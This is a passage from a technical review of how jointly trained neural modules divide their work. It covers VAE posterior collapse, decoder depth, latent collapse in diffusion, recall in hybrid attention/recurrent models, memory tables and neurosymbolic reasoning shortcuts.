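| Loss | 329.1 | 329.8 | 358.5 | 357.9 |

Extra encoder training prevented collapse on both datasets, so the order of learning matters. But the last two rows also support the coding-cost argument. The difference between those rows is roughly the mismatch term, which was 1.6 nats on Yahoo and 1.0 on Yelp when the network used its code. On Yahoo, using the code improved the estimate of −log p(x) by 0.8 nats, less than the mismatch term, so the collapsed network had the lower loss. On Yelp the improvement was 1.4 nats, more than the mismatch term, so the network that used its code had the lower loss.

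Coding cost can therefore explain why a network that collapses on Yahoo stays collapsed. It can't explain the collapse on Yelp, where the collapsed solution has a higher loss. The lagging encoder is a better explanation there. The differences in loss are small, though, and separate runs varied by about 0.2 nats.

He and colleagues ran two further experiments that varied the penalty on the code. In the first, they multiplied the penalty on Yahoo by a constant. The code carried 19.1 nats at a multiplier of 0.2, 6.3 at 0.4, 0.3 at 0.6 and none at 0.8. This pattern is what we should expect if training balances the penalty against the code's benefit. In the second, the penalty started at zero and rose steadily to its full value. The Yahoo code ended up empty when the rise took 30,000 steps, but kept 4.3 nats when it took 100,000. Both networks finished training on the same loss function, so the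 difference must come from earlier in training.

A higher learning rate for the encoder did not help. At two, four and six times the decoder's rate, the code still collapsed, and at eight times or more, training became unstable. The extra updates work better but make training take two to four times as long. *A Batch Normalized Inference Network Keeps the KL Vanishing Away* (2020) accepts the lag explanation but objects to the longer training time, and avoids the lag by normalising the encoder's output.

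### What a deeper decoder leaves to the encoder

A strong decoder can make an encoder unnecessary, but it can also make the encoder's code more useful. In *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, He, Chen and colleagues (2021) hid 75% of the patches in each photograph. An encoder with 24 transformer blocks processed the visible patches, and a small decoder reconstructed the missing pixels from the encoder's output and placeholders for the missing patches. This decoder gets information about the photograph only through the encoder's code, so it has to use the code.

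After training, they discarded the decoder and tested the encoder on object recognition. In one test, they trained a linear probe on the frozen encoder's output. In the other, they also fine-tuned the encoder.

| Blocks in the decoder | Accuracy with frozen encoder | Accuracy with fine-tuned encoder |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.5% | 84.8% |
| 2 | 70.0% | 84.9% |
| 4 | 71.9% | 84.9% |
| 8 | 73.5% | 84.9% |
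| 12 | 73.3% | 84.4% |

The paper's explanation is that the last few layers of an autoencoder specialise in reconstructing pixels, which helps little with recognising objects. If the decoder has only one block, some of those layers must belong to the encoder. A decoder with eight blocks can do the reconstruction itself, which leaves the encoder's output more abstract. Fine-tuning can adapt the encoder's last layers to a new task, so decoder depth hardly affects the results in the last column.

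That explanation fits the numbers well, including the lack of any gain beyond eight blocks, but the evidence is indirect because nobody in this study looked for reconstruction work in the encoder's last layers. Also, the frozen test measures how easily a linear probe can read an object's identity from the code, and the fine-tuned results suggest that an encoder trained with a one-block decoder has learned nearly as much.

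Another result in the paper may have a similar cause. When the encoder received the placeholders too, frozen accuracy fell from 73.5% to 59.6%. Kaiming He and colleagues attribute this to a difference between training and use, because complete photographs contain no placeholders. Another possible cause is that the placeholders let the encoder begin filling in the missing patches, which would otherwise be the decoder's job.

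### How many layers each module needs

Translation systems have usually had as many decoder layers as encoder layers. *Deep Encoder, Shallow Decoder* (Kasai, Pappas and colleagues, 2020) compared this design with one that has twelve encoder layers and a single decoder layer. Some of the decoders were autoregressive, producing one word at a time. Others, called CMLM and DisCo, predicted all the words at once and then revised them over several rounds. The table gives English-to-German scores on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. For the last column, the researchers rearranged the English words into German order before training and testing.

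| Decoder | Encoder and decoder layers | Normal English | Rearranged English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | 6 and 6 | 28.3 | 32.6 |
| Autoregressive | 12 and 1 | 28.3 | 32.6 |
| DisCo | 6 and 6 | 27.4 | 31.0 |
| DisCo | 12 and 1 | 26.8 | 31.6 |
| CMLM | 6 and 6 | 27.4 | 31.7 |
| CMLM | 12 and 1 | 26.3 | 31.0 |

The autoregressive system's score did not fall, and it translated single sentences more than 2.5 times as fast. With six encoder layers and one decoder layer it scored only 27.4, so the additional encoder layers must have made up for the missing decoder layers. Among the six other language directions, the score fell by 0.8 from English to Romanian and by at most 0.4 in the rest.

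The decoders that predict all words at once did need their layers. Kasai and colleagues suspected that one reason was word order, which an autoregressive decoder can work out from the words it has already written. If so, rearranging the English should help an all-at-once decoder most when it is shallow, and it did. The shallow DisCo system overtook the deep one, but the shallow CMLM system still trailed its deep counterpart, so word order is not the only reason.

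These experiments show that an encoder can take over much of an autoregressive decoder's work when the decoder is too small to do it, but not that training would put the work in the encoder if both modules were deep. Faster translation was a reason for the designers to choose a small decoder, but the loss didn't reward speed.

How much an extra layer helps also depends on what the module can already do. In *Beyond Decoder-only* (2025), the encoder of a translation system includes a large language model. Adding layers on the encoder side brought only modest gains, while the decoder's depth mattered more.

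The need for deeper decoders when many words appear at once shows up again in diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens a block at a time. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*, trained models in which an encoder processes the finished text and a decoder fills in the next block. They tried different divisions of the layers for 142 combinations of block size, model size and training compute. With b tokens per block, the best share of layers for the decoder was about

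0.556 + 0.043 · log₂ b

This gives 69% for blocks of 8 tokens and 77% for blocks of 32. Model size and compute hardly mattered. The best division is therefore nearly the opposite of the twelve-and-one design for translation. A plausible reason is that the tokens in a larger block have less finished text next to them, so the decoder has to work out more of their relations itself. The loss was nearly flat around the best division, so several divisions were almost equally efficient.

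*Cola2* (2026) divides its parameters between a diffusion model that generates codes and a decoder that turns them into text. At three billion parameters in total, a split of two billion for the diffusion model and one billion for the decoder beat the other splits by 3.3 to 4.4 points. The decoder clearly uses the codes. Setting them to zero lowered accuracy, and shuffling them, which gave the decoder realistic codes with the wrong meaning, lowered it most.

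### Skills that gain from a larger encoder

Enlarging one module at a time can show which skills benefit from that module's size. In *Encoder-Decoder Gemma*, Zhang, Moiseev and colleagues (2025) built encoder-decoder models from Google's Gemma 2 language models, which have about two and nine billion parameters. The last column below shows how much of the total improvement came from enlarging the encoder alone.

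| Test | 2B encoder, 2B decoder | 9B encoder, 2B decoder | 9B encoder, 9B decoder | Encoder's share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 75.6 | 84.6 | 85.6 | 90% |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 51.2 | 66.2 | 75.2 | 63% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 46.8 | 60.3 | 71.3 | 55% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 41.7 | 48.7 | 72.8 | 23% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 24.2 | 23.6 | 37.8 | none |
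| BBH (reasoning in written steps) | 51.9 | 51.6 | 74.7 | none |

The encoder processes only the question. If the answer is a word or a letter, the encoder can do most of the computation before the decoder starts. When a model writes out a chain of reasoning, only the decoder processes each new step, so a larger encoder can contribute less. After further training on instructions and human feedback, BBH scores followed the same pattern, at 57.5, 57.6 and 76.4.

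However, training alone did not determine this result, because both modules started as copies of pretrained language models, and the larger encoder brought the larger model's knowledge with it. There was also no model with a small encoder and a large decoder. The table shows where additional capacity is useful, but the skills might have developed in different modules if both had been trained jointly from scratch.

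In *Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch with 150 million to 8 billion parameters and an encoder and decoder of equal depth. When they left the encoder only one token of text, the models became much worse at predicting short continuations. Larger models worsened less, perhaps because a larger decoder can do more without the encoder. They list unequal depths as a question for future work. *T5Gemma 2* (2025), a later Google model, also has modules of roughly equal size.

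### When the encoder makes its code too simple

Image generators often combine an autoencoder with a diffusion model. The diffusion model learns to recover the autoencoder's codes from noisy versions of them, and it can then generate new codes from pure noise. *Foundations of Diffusion Models in General State Spaces* (2025) describes the usual two-stage procedure, which first trains the autoencoder and then trains the diffusion model on its fixed codes. Training both together could let the encoder learn codes that suit the diffusion model.

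In practice, the encoder learns codes that are too easy for the diffusion model to predict. Suppose two images have the codes 1 and −1, and so much noise is added that no model can tell them apart. The best guess is 0, with a squared error of 1. If the encoder changes the codes to 0.1 and −0.1, the error falls to 0.01, although the diffusion model has not improved. *Diffusion As Self-Distillation* (2025) shows that the diffusion loss contains a term for this kind of variance, so gradient descent shrinks the spread of the codes. In its experiment, the codes' effective rank, roughly the number of independent directions in which they vary, quickly dropped to nearly 1, and the decoder could no longer learn to reconstruct images.

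*SpeeDiff* (2026) found the same failure. The encoder learned codes that were easy for the diffusion model to fit but no longer contained what the decoder needed, so the diffusion model achieved a very low loss while the whole system became useless. The efficiency argument is right about the direction of training here, but a prediction based on what an efficient image generator needs would have been wrong.

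The remedies change which gradients reach the encoder or what its code must preserve. REPA-E, a 2025 method for training the two modules together, blocks the diffusion loss's gradients from reaching the encoder. *Diffusion As Self-Distillation* blocks only the gradients that pass through the target codes, so the loss can no longer shrink those codes but can still influence the encoder through the noisy codes that the diffusion model receives. *SpeeDiff* adds feedback from the reconstructed pixels.

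The problem also occurs outside image models. *How to Train Your Latent Diffusion Language Model* (2026) prevents collapse in a text model by requiring the code to preserve the activity of a pretrained text encoder. *Stochastic and Non-local Closure Modeling for Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2025) reports the same collapse in a model of physical systems and prevents it with a Kullback–Leibler penalty. The penalty applies to the codes of a whole batch taken together, so the codes must spread out to match the prior. In a variational autoencoder, such a penalty instead discourages the code from carrying information about the input, because it applies to each input's code separately and is lowest when all inputs have the same distribution of codes.

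### Answering without the image

A vision-language model combines an image encoder with a language model that writes the answer. The language model is usually trained on text first, so it can answer many questions before it is given any images. *BTS* (2026) points out that one can remove the image from the prompt and run the same network on the question alone.

*HumanVQA* (2026) tested a range of models with and without the image on 960 multiple-choice questions. They answered 49% to 60% correctly without the image and 57% to 94% with it. Some of the correct answers without the image were lucky guesses, but the wording of the questions and general knowledge also helped. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) used a language model to write several versions of questions about the same 540 images. All eleven models tested did worse on questions written from the image alone, whose wording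 contains fewer clues to the answer.

The code-length argument doesn't apply directly, because these models aren't penalised for using information from the image. But a strong decoder can still reduce what the encoder learns, for the same reason that one modality can limit what is learned from another. Suppose a question asks what colour a banana is, and the language model already gives "yellow" a probability of 0.9. Under cross-entropy, the error signal for that answer is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. If the model gave four colours equal probability, the signal would be 0.75. Questions that the language model can answer without the image therefore do little to train its connection to the image.

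A model that can answer correctly without the image may still use the image when it has one. *Believing Is Seeing* (2026) examined what eleven open models do when an image contradicts their expectations. The answer depended on both how clear the image was and how strong the expectation was. Blurring the object that contradicted the expectation could change the answer, while blurring an equal area elsewhere did not. Information about the object reached the answer in the second half of the network, through a small set of attention heads. The models used these heads whether or not the image matched their expectations, so knowledge from text competes with the image's influence but doesn't eliminate it.

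The division of work can also change while the model writes. Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, blocked direct access to the image partway through an answer but kept everything the network had already computed. Accuracy fell if they did this before the model had stated the relevant attribute. The language model may therefore not have copied all it needs from the image by the time it finishes processing the question, depending on how the answer unfolds, in which case a test at that point would underestimate how much it still depends on the image.

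## Where does recall go when one component can do it cheaply?

In many of the systems discussed so far, several modules could have learned the same skill about as easily. Hybrid language models give one kind of module a clear advantage. They mix attention layers, which keep every earlier token available, with recurrent layers, which compress the earlier text into a state of fixed size. The recurrent layers are usually linear attention or state-space layers, such as Gated DeltaNet or Mamba. Designers use them because the compute they need per token doesn't grow with the length of the text.

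In recall from the prompt, the model is given a list such as "cherry = steel, mango = wood" and must answer that the value of mango is "wood". Attention layers mostly do this, as expected, but the usual explanation, that the recurrent state is too small, accounts for only part of the evidence.

### Two ways to store a list

An attention layer stores a key vector kᵢ and a value vector vᵢ for each earlier token. To look something up, it computes a query q and returns a weighted sum of the values:

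Σᵢ wᵢ · vᵢ, where wᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ)

A typical recurrent layer adds every pair into a single matrix M and reads from that:

M ← a·M + k·vᵀ, output = Mᵀq

The factor a makes old entries fade. Suppose M holds two pairs without fading, and their keys have length 1 and a dot product k₁·k₂ of 0.3. The query k₁ then returns v₁ + 0.3·v₂, which mixes some of the second value into the first. Attention with the same keys and the query 10·k₁ gives the second value a weight of only 0.0009, because the exponential magnifies the difference between the scores of 10 and 3.

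To recall the values of n keys exactly, where each value can be any string of b bits, a recurrent model needs a state of at least n·b bits. There are 2^(n·b) possible lists of values, so if the state is smaller, two different lists must produce the same state, and the model will give the same answers for both. *Simple linear attention language models balance the recall-throughput tradeoff* (2024) proves a lower bound on the state that any recurrent model needs for exact recall. For Mamba, *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) finds that the necessary memory grows linearly with the number of facts and logarithmically with the size of the vocabulary, as n·b does.

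If each value is one of 131,072 tokens, it takes 17 bits to store, so a list of 10,000 pairs needs 170,000 bits, or about 21 KiB. In *Constant-Memory Recall*, Larson (2026) trained a small recurrent network with a state of 32 KiB, or 262,144 bits. By this count, the 10,000 pairs would fit, and recall would become impossible only above 15,420 pairs. Attention has no such limit because its store grows with the text.

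Trained networks stay far below the limit. Larson's network recalled 32 pairs with 99.95% accuracy when it had to choose among the values in the list, and the answers to all 32 questions amount to at most 160 bits. With 48 pairs it stayed near chance, but Larson trained that version only a quarter as much, so the result doesn't establish the network's capacity. State size still affects recall in practice. In *Chain-of-Thought and Compressed Looped Transformers* (2026), a linear-attention network's recall improved as its state grew, and longer lists needed larger states, while full attention averaged at least 99.9% throughout.

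A recurrent network can also fail for reasons unrelated to capacity. *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences* (Boesch and Wee, 2026) reports that networks able to recall 32 pairs fell to chance when they had to find only four pairs among distractors. Training the same architecture on a schedule based on distance raised accuracy from 0.021 to 1.000.

### Turning off attention

Michalak and Abreu (2025), in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, tested whether three hybrids, RecurrentGemma-2B, RecurrentGemma-9B and Jamba-Mini-1.6, could find a sentence about San Francisco hidden in up to 4,096 tokens of unrelated essays. When they turned off every attention head while the models wrote their answers, accuracy fell to 0% in all three. Repeating the text and the question in the prompt, a technique meant to help recurrent models, did not restore accuracy.

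Jamba without attention lost 6.6 points on GLUE, a set of basic language tests, but about 42 points on the exam questions of MMLU. This doesn't necessarily mean that attention stores the knowledge, because MMLU also requires the model to find the letter that belongs to its chosen answer, which is itself a kind of recall. In *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, Bick, Xing and Gu (2025) disabled a single attention head in a cut-down version of Llama-3.1-8B. The model's MMLU accuracy fell from 66% to 25%, which is chance level, while its average on six tests of knowledge and common sense stayed at 39%.

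Michalak and Abreu also kept only the heads that focused on the fewest tokens. About 15% of the heads were enough for near-perfect recall, and Jamba then lost only six points on MMLU. However, they reselected the heads as the model ran, so different heads may have been kept at different moments, and the result doesn't show that recall depends on one fixed 15%.

A more selective test lets the model read a text normally and then deletes one of its two stores before the question arrives. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, did this with dictionaries of 15 to 30 entries, and with instructions to answer in a particular language:

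| Model | Lookup, both stores | Lookup, attention store only | Lookup, recurrent state only | Language, both stores | Language, attention store only | Language, recurrent state only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 100% | 89% | 0% | 97% | 1% | 70% |
| Falcon-H1-3B | 100% | 64% | 0% | 94% | 1% | 79% |
| Kimi-Linear-48B | 99% | 94% | 0% | 94% | 0% | 77% |
| Olmo-Hybrid-7B | 99% | 99% | 0% | 97% | 1% | 72% |
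| Jamba2-3B | 59% | 77% | 0% | 63% | 7% | 55% |

This is close to a double dissociation. But some of the damage could occur because the model was never trained with a store deleted. Afendulev and colleagues therefore combined the attention store from one text with the recurrent state from another. Every answer from Qwen3.5-4B then gave the dictionary value from the first text in the language of the second.

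The recurrent state seems to keep the gist of a list but not its exact items. After a list of words such as "bed", "pillow" and "dream", Qwen3.5-4B with only its recurrent state wrongly classified related words, such as "sleep", as list items 87% of the time. The rate for unrelated words was 10%.

Answering ordinary questions about long documents depends on both attention and the recurrent state. In *Balancing Memory Pathways*, Lee, Singh and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen3.5-4B answered 30.2% of such questions correctly when both could carry information from the document, 20.2% with attention alone and 5.1% with the recurrent state alone. Attention alone kept 63% of the accuracy when the answer appeared word for word in the document and 46% when it did not.

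### A few heads, with help from other layers

The lookup itself can depend on very few attention heads. Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026), in *The Key Handoff*, tested models on two-step questions. For example, if the ball belongs to Alice and Alice is in the garden, where is the ball? They copied the network's activity at the last token from one story into another and measured how the preferred answer changed. In Nemotron-H, copying only the resulting changes in eight heads of one attention layer reproduced almost all of the effect. In Granite-H, eight heads reproduced 69% to 75% of it.

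These heads need a query, and the recurrent layers build it. In Qwen3.5-9B, three recurrent layers come just before the attention layer that begins the lookup. Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *Who Asks, Who Answers*, copied the output of those three layers from a prompt with a question about one key into a prompt with a question about another. The model then answered the first prompt's question in 99% of cases.

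Ablation alone would have been misleading about where recall happens. Disabling those same three layers left accuracy at 100% because later attention layers recovered the answer, although the equivalent ablation in the smaller Qwen3.5-0.8B reduced it to 13%. Disabling just the network's first recurrent layer reduced recall to 5% or less in every model that Zeng and colleagues studied, even though recall only needs the early recurrent layers to pass on which token is present. When they replaced the first three layers' recurrent computation with a linear map that treats each token separately, recall in Qwen3.5-9B returned to 100%, while its general text prediction remained much worse than normal.

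Recurrent layers can also do a little of the lookup. Kale and colleagues replaced the memory of the recurrent layers that follow Nemotron-H's last attention layer. The odds of "kitchen" over "garden" were 2.7 times higher with a memory in which Alice was in the kitchen than with one in which she was in the garden. Four of the seven hybrids they tested showed such an effect. It usually didn't change the model's first choice, but it contradicts Michalak and Abreu's conclusion that recall depends exclusively on attention. Architecture doesn't determine which hybrids show the effect. Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 did, but Nano-12B-v2, the larger model from which NVIDIA derived the 9B model, did not.

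### Why attention handles short lists too

Thirty 17-bit values need only 510 bits, so the capacity limit can't explain why the recurrent state scored zero on dictionaries of 15 to 30 entries. Larson's small network learned lists of about that length without attention.

Differences in compute can't explain where recall goes either, because the training loss doesn't penalize compute. An attention layer does more computation for each new token as the text grows, while a recurrent layer does the same amount. Anyone who ranked the two by compute would have wrongly predicted that recurrent layers recall every list that fits in their state.

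Learning speed is a more plausible explanation. According to *Physics of Language Models* (2026), linear recurrent layers are far slower than attention at learning to recall information from more than a few hundred tokens back. In a hybrid, attention would therefore usually learn the skill first. Fine-tuning had a similar effect on Lee and colleagues' model, raising accuracy with attention alone from 20.2% to 25.0% while accuracy with the recurrent state alone stayed at about 5%.

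The next experiment added a second loss, computed with attention blocked from the earlier text so that only the recurrent state could carry the information. With the same total training computation, average accuracy across six sets of questions was 3.9 percentage points higher than after ordinary fine-tuning. The model also did much better when it had only its recurrent state. Ordinary training had therefore left useful recurrent capacity unused. Training a hybrid from scratch with a lower learning rate for attention, then checking whether short-range recall moved, would directly test the learning-speed explanation.

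### Adding a lookup table

The lists above exist only in the prompt, but a language model also has to store facts from its training data in its weights. Some designs add a module for this. A memory layer works much like attention, but its keys and values are trained parameters rather than computed from the current text. *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys* (2019) reports that a 12-layer transformer with one memory layer outperformed a 24-layer transformer and ran twice as fast. The version in *Memory Layers at Scale* (2024) replaces a feed-forward layer, which processes each position separately. It has millions of key–value pairs and uses only the best matches for each token.

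DeepSeek's Engram, which Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, introduced in January 2026, is simpler still. At each position, it takes the last two and the last three tokens and uses a hash, a fixed formula, to convert each group into row numbers in a large table. A gate then decides how much of the retrieved information to add:

α = σ( h·k / √d )

Here h is the normalised hidden state, k is a normalised vector computed from the retrieved rows, d is the dimension of both vectors, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. The gate tends to open at the end of names and set phrases, such as "Alexander the Great".

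Cheng and colleagues compared two models with 26.7 billion parameters each, trained on the same data and with the same number of active parameters per token. One had 72 routed experts per layer. The other had 55, and the parameters saved went to a 5.7-billion-parameter memory.

| Test | Experts only | Experts and memory |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 48.8 | 50.7 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 57.4 | 60.4 |
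| BBH (reasoning) | 50.9 | 55.9 |
| Finding several items in a long text | 84.2 | 97.0 |

The researchers switched off the memory's output in the trained model to see what had moved into it. The model kept only 29% of its TriviaQA score and at most 44% of its scores on the other factual tests, but 81% to 93% on reading comprehension, where the answer is in the prompt. This implies a TriviaQA score of about 15 without the memory, far below the 48.8 of the model that never had one. Ordinary layers and experts can evidently support most of the correct answers, but they did not do so in the model trained with a memory table.

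The table may not contain whole facts. Each lookup uses at most three tokens, so the table may mainly supply the meaning of a name. A network that fails to recognise "Diana, Princess of Wales" can't use anything else it has stored about her. Cheng and colleagues also warn that switching off the memory creates a mismatch with training, which may add to the damage.

The other layers changed as well. Cheng and colleagues compared how the two models represented named entities at each layer, and found that layer 5 of the model with memory most resembled layer 12 of the model without it. Activity in the early layers of the model with memory was also closer to the final prediction. Their explanation is that an ordinary transformer uses several early layers to assemble the meaning of a name, and the table frees those layers for other work. That would explain the surprising result that reasoning and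 recall from long texts improved more than trivia did.

The facts did move to the table, which needs less computation to recall them than several layers do. But the designers also gave the table five times the normal learning rate and exempted it from weight decay. Either the faster learning or the freedom to use large weights could be why the facts moved there. In smaller models, prediction was best when the table received about 20% to 25% of the parameters that are inactive for any given token, and it got worse when the table took a larger share from the experts. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a scaled-up version with 196 billion parameters in two Engram modules.

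### When two modules can store facts equally well

An ordinary transformer can store facts in the weights of its attention layers or its feed-forward layers. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (Nichani, Lee and Bietti, 2024) studied both possibilities in a transformer with one layer of each kind. Each input contained a subject, such as a country, and a relation, such as "capital", mixed in with irrelevant tokens. The network had to produce the matching answer.

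The network can provably answer every question if either the number of attention weights or the number of feed-forward weights grows roughly in proportion to the number of facts. The attention weights can link each subject and each relation to all its possible answers, and the right answer is the one linked to both. Alternatively, attention can pass the subject and relation on unchanged, and the feed-forward layer can store the answer for each pair.

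In experiments by Nichani and colleagues, the number of facts that a network could learn grew linearly with its total number of parameters, for many ways of dividing them between the attention and feed-forward layers. With 32 subjects and 32 relations (1,024 facts), networks could trade feed-forward parameters for attention parameters, or the reverse, and still reach almost 100% accuracy. Parameter counts therefore can't predict where the facts will be when both layers have room, and Nichani and colleagues did not measure where training put them in that case. In large language models, several studies that Cheng and colleagues review trace factual recall to particular feed-forward layers. If that is right, something other than the number of parameters must favour those layers.

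We can predict that attention will pick out the subject and the relation, because a feed-forward layer processes one position at a time and can't search the text for them. The network needed enough attention parameters for this step however large its feed-forward layer was. Similarly, Engram's table can't answer questions about a long passage from three tokens, and a recurrent state can hold only a limited amount. Predictions based on such limits hold whatever solution training finds. For short lists and stored facts, which either module could handle, compute and parameter counts were poor guides to location, and learning speed may matter more.

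## Do modules do the jobs they are named for?

A designer can partly determine what a module does by restricting it, for example by letting a lookup table read only three tokens. Many designers use a weaker method, giving each module a name, a place in the system and inputs that suit its intended job, then training the whole system on the final answer. This should work according to the efficiency argument, because a module designed for counting ought to be the easiest place to learn to count.

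### Modules called "find" and "count"

In *Neural Module Networks* (2015), Andreas and colleagues introduced this idea for answering questions about images. Their system works out the steps each question requires and assembles a network from a stock of small reusable modules. *Survey of Recent Advances in Visual Question Answering* (2017) describes some of these modules. "Find" marks the relevant region of the image, "describe" answers from the image and that region, and "measure" uses only the marked region to judge whether something exists or how many there are. The modules learn jointly, and Andreas and colleagues wrote that their specialization "arises naturally from the training objective". *Learning to Reason* (2017), a later version of the design, more cautiously named modules for their "potential functionality".

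Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020), in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, measured whether the names were accurate. Their system saw two images and had to decide whether a sentence about them was true. For "All the dogs are black", the assembled program is

equal( count(find[dogs]), count(filter[black](find[dogs])) )

A separate detector proposes boxes around objects. "Find" should give a high probability to every box with a dog in it, and "filter" should keep only the black dogs. The researchers supplied the right program for each sentence, so no errors could come from assembling the modules wrongly. They trained the modules only on whether the sentence was true and compared the trained modules' outputs with boxes that people had drawn for 536 examples.

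The system judged 71.2% of the sentences correctly, almost as many as a similar model without modules (71.7%). But its intermediate outputs had an F1 score of only 0.11, when the highest score possible with the proposed boxes was 0.89.

One cause was that the "count" module received the boxes' visual features as well as their probabilities, so it could do some of the finding and filtering itself. Subramanian and colleagues replaced it with two simpler versions that receive no visual features. One just adds up the probabilities. The other has fewer than 300 parameters and learns to ignore overlapping boxes and boxes with low probabilities.

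Another cause was how the system represents words. In a transformer, the representation of "car" in "red car" can also contain "red", so "find" may locate only red cars and leave "filter" with nothing to do. The researchers therefore blanked out the words a module was not supposed to use. They also tried training "find" and "filter" first on another dataset with labelled boxes.

| Version | Accuracy | F1 of intermediate outputs |
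|---|---|---|
| "Count" receives visual features | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| "Count" adds up probabilities | 68.4% | 0.28 |
| "Count" also handles overlap | 69.6% | 0.28 |
| The same, with other words blanked out | 67.3% | 0.33 |
| The same, with labelled boxes first | 69.6% | 0.36 |
| The same, with both | 68.7% | 0.47 |

Limiting "count" helped, but it can't guarantee that "find" marks the right objects. If a picture contains three dogs, three boxes marked with high confidence around cats also add up to 3, and the mistake can be detected only from other pictures. Even the best version reached little more than half of the possible score. It did well on common objects such as dogs (0.71) and badly on rare ones such as safety pins (0.05).

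On questions about passages of text, extra supervision improved the modules without reducing accuracy. Subramanian and colleagues used simple rules to generate labels for the modules that find numbers and dates. The average error of the intermediate outputs fell from 11.2 to 6.5, and the score for final answers rose slightly, from 65.3 to 65.7.

Modules that do their named jobs might also handle new combinations of steps better, but the evidence is mixed. In one test with text, the training questions asked about maximums and "greater than", while the test questions asked about minimums and "less than". Supervising the modules raised the score from 32.3 to 78.3. With images, the system with the least accurate intermediate outputs tended to generalise best.

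### Right answers from wrong readings

"Count" could take over other modules' work because it was learning too. In neurosymbolic systems, a learned recogniser turns an image into concepts, such as digits, and fixed logical rules turn those concepts into an answer. The rules can't take over the recogniser's work because they don't learn. However, the recogniser can still learn the wrong concepts and lead to right answers, which researchers call a reasoning shortcut.

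*Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (2025) gives a very simple example. The recogniser reads two handwritten digits, each 0 or 1, and the fixed rule is exclusive-or, which gives 1 if the digits differ and 0 if they are the same. Suppose the recogniser reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0:

| True digits | Right answer | Swapped reading | Answer from the swapped reading |
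|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

The answer is always right, so more examples of the same kind can't correct the recogniser. The efficiency argument can't predict which reading the recogniser will learn, either. If its last step is a weighted sum that means "1" when it is positive, reversing the signs of those weights turns the correct reading into the swapped one without changing the number of parameters, the computation or the size of the weights. According to *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025), nothing in training favours either reading.

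If the same recogniser reads both digits, either a label for a single digit or a second rule that treats 0 and 1 differently is enough to rule out a complete swap. For example, if the system must also say whether both digits are 1, a recogniser that swaps 0 and 1 would make it wrongly answer yes for two 0s.

Exclusive-or over three digits works too, because swapping all three reverses the answer. Marconato and colleagues, in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023), show that two labelled combinations then settle the matter. Let α(0) and α(1) be the recogniser's readings of a 0 and a 1, and let ⊕ stand for exclusive-or:

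α(0) ⊕ α(0) ⊕ α(0) = 0, so α(0) = 0

α(0) ⊕ α(0) ⊕ α(1) = 1, so α(1) = 1

This works only if the recogniser reads each digit separately and in the same way. If it reads all three together, it can mistake one combination for another and still lead to the right answer. Four of the eight combinations have the answer 0 and four have the answer 1, so the recogniser can replace each combination with any of the four that share its answer. That leaves 4⁴ × 4⁴ = 65,536 ways of reading the digits that always give the right answer, even when training covers every combination. Using one recogniser for all positions rules out all but one of them.

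Gaps in the data can also allow shortcuts. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* gives an example in which the system learns only that 4 and 5 add up to 9, and that 3 and 2 add up to 5. Ten pairs of digits add up to 9 and six add up to 5, so 60 readings of these four digits fit the data. Adding a pair of 4s with the answer 8 would determine the reading of 4, and therefore of 5.

Some shortcuts merge concepts instead of swapping them. *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* (2026) describes a driving system that confuses pedestrians with red lights. The system still stops when it should, because both require stopping, but the confusion will cause errors in any later task that depends on distinguishing them.

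A designer could add a decoder trained to reconstruct the image from the concepts. This would discourage merging, because a single concept for pedestrians and red lights wouldn't specify which one to draw. It wouldn't prevent a swap, since the decoder can learn to draw a 0 whenever the recogniser outputs a 1. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato and Teso, 2023) discusses the limits of this remedy and of labelling concepts directly.

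It would help if the system's probabilities at least reflected that it could not tell the two readings apart. Given a 0 and a 1, an appropriately uncertain recogniser would assign probability 0.5 to "0, 1" and 0.5 to "1, 0", and both lead to the right answer. But most neurosymbolic systems treat the digits as independent. If each digit is a 1 with probability 0.5, then "0, 0" and "1, 1" get 0.25 each, and the answer is wrong half the time. Training therefore pushes such a system towards confidence in one reading, which may be the wrong one.

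Checking for shortcuts in advance is possible in small cases but hard in general. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules and proves that deciding whether a task has no shortcuts is coNP-complete. A shortcut is therefore easy to verify once found, but no known method can quickly rule out shortcuts for every set of rules.

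### Sub-policies that take over or last one step

In reinforcement learning, a system learns to choose actions that earn reward. Hierarchical versions add options, which are sub-policies that each take control for a while and then return it. A designer might hope that one option learns to leave a room and another to cross a corridor.

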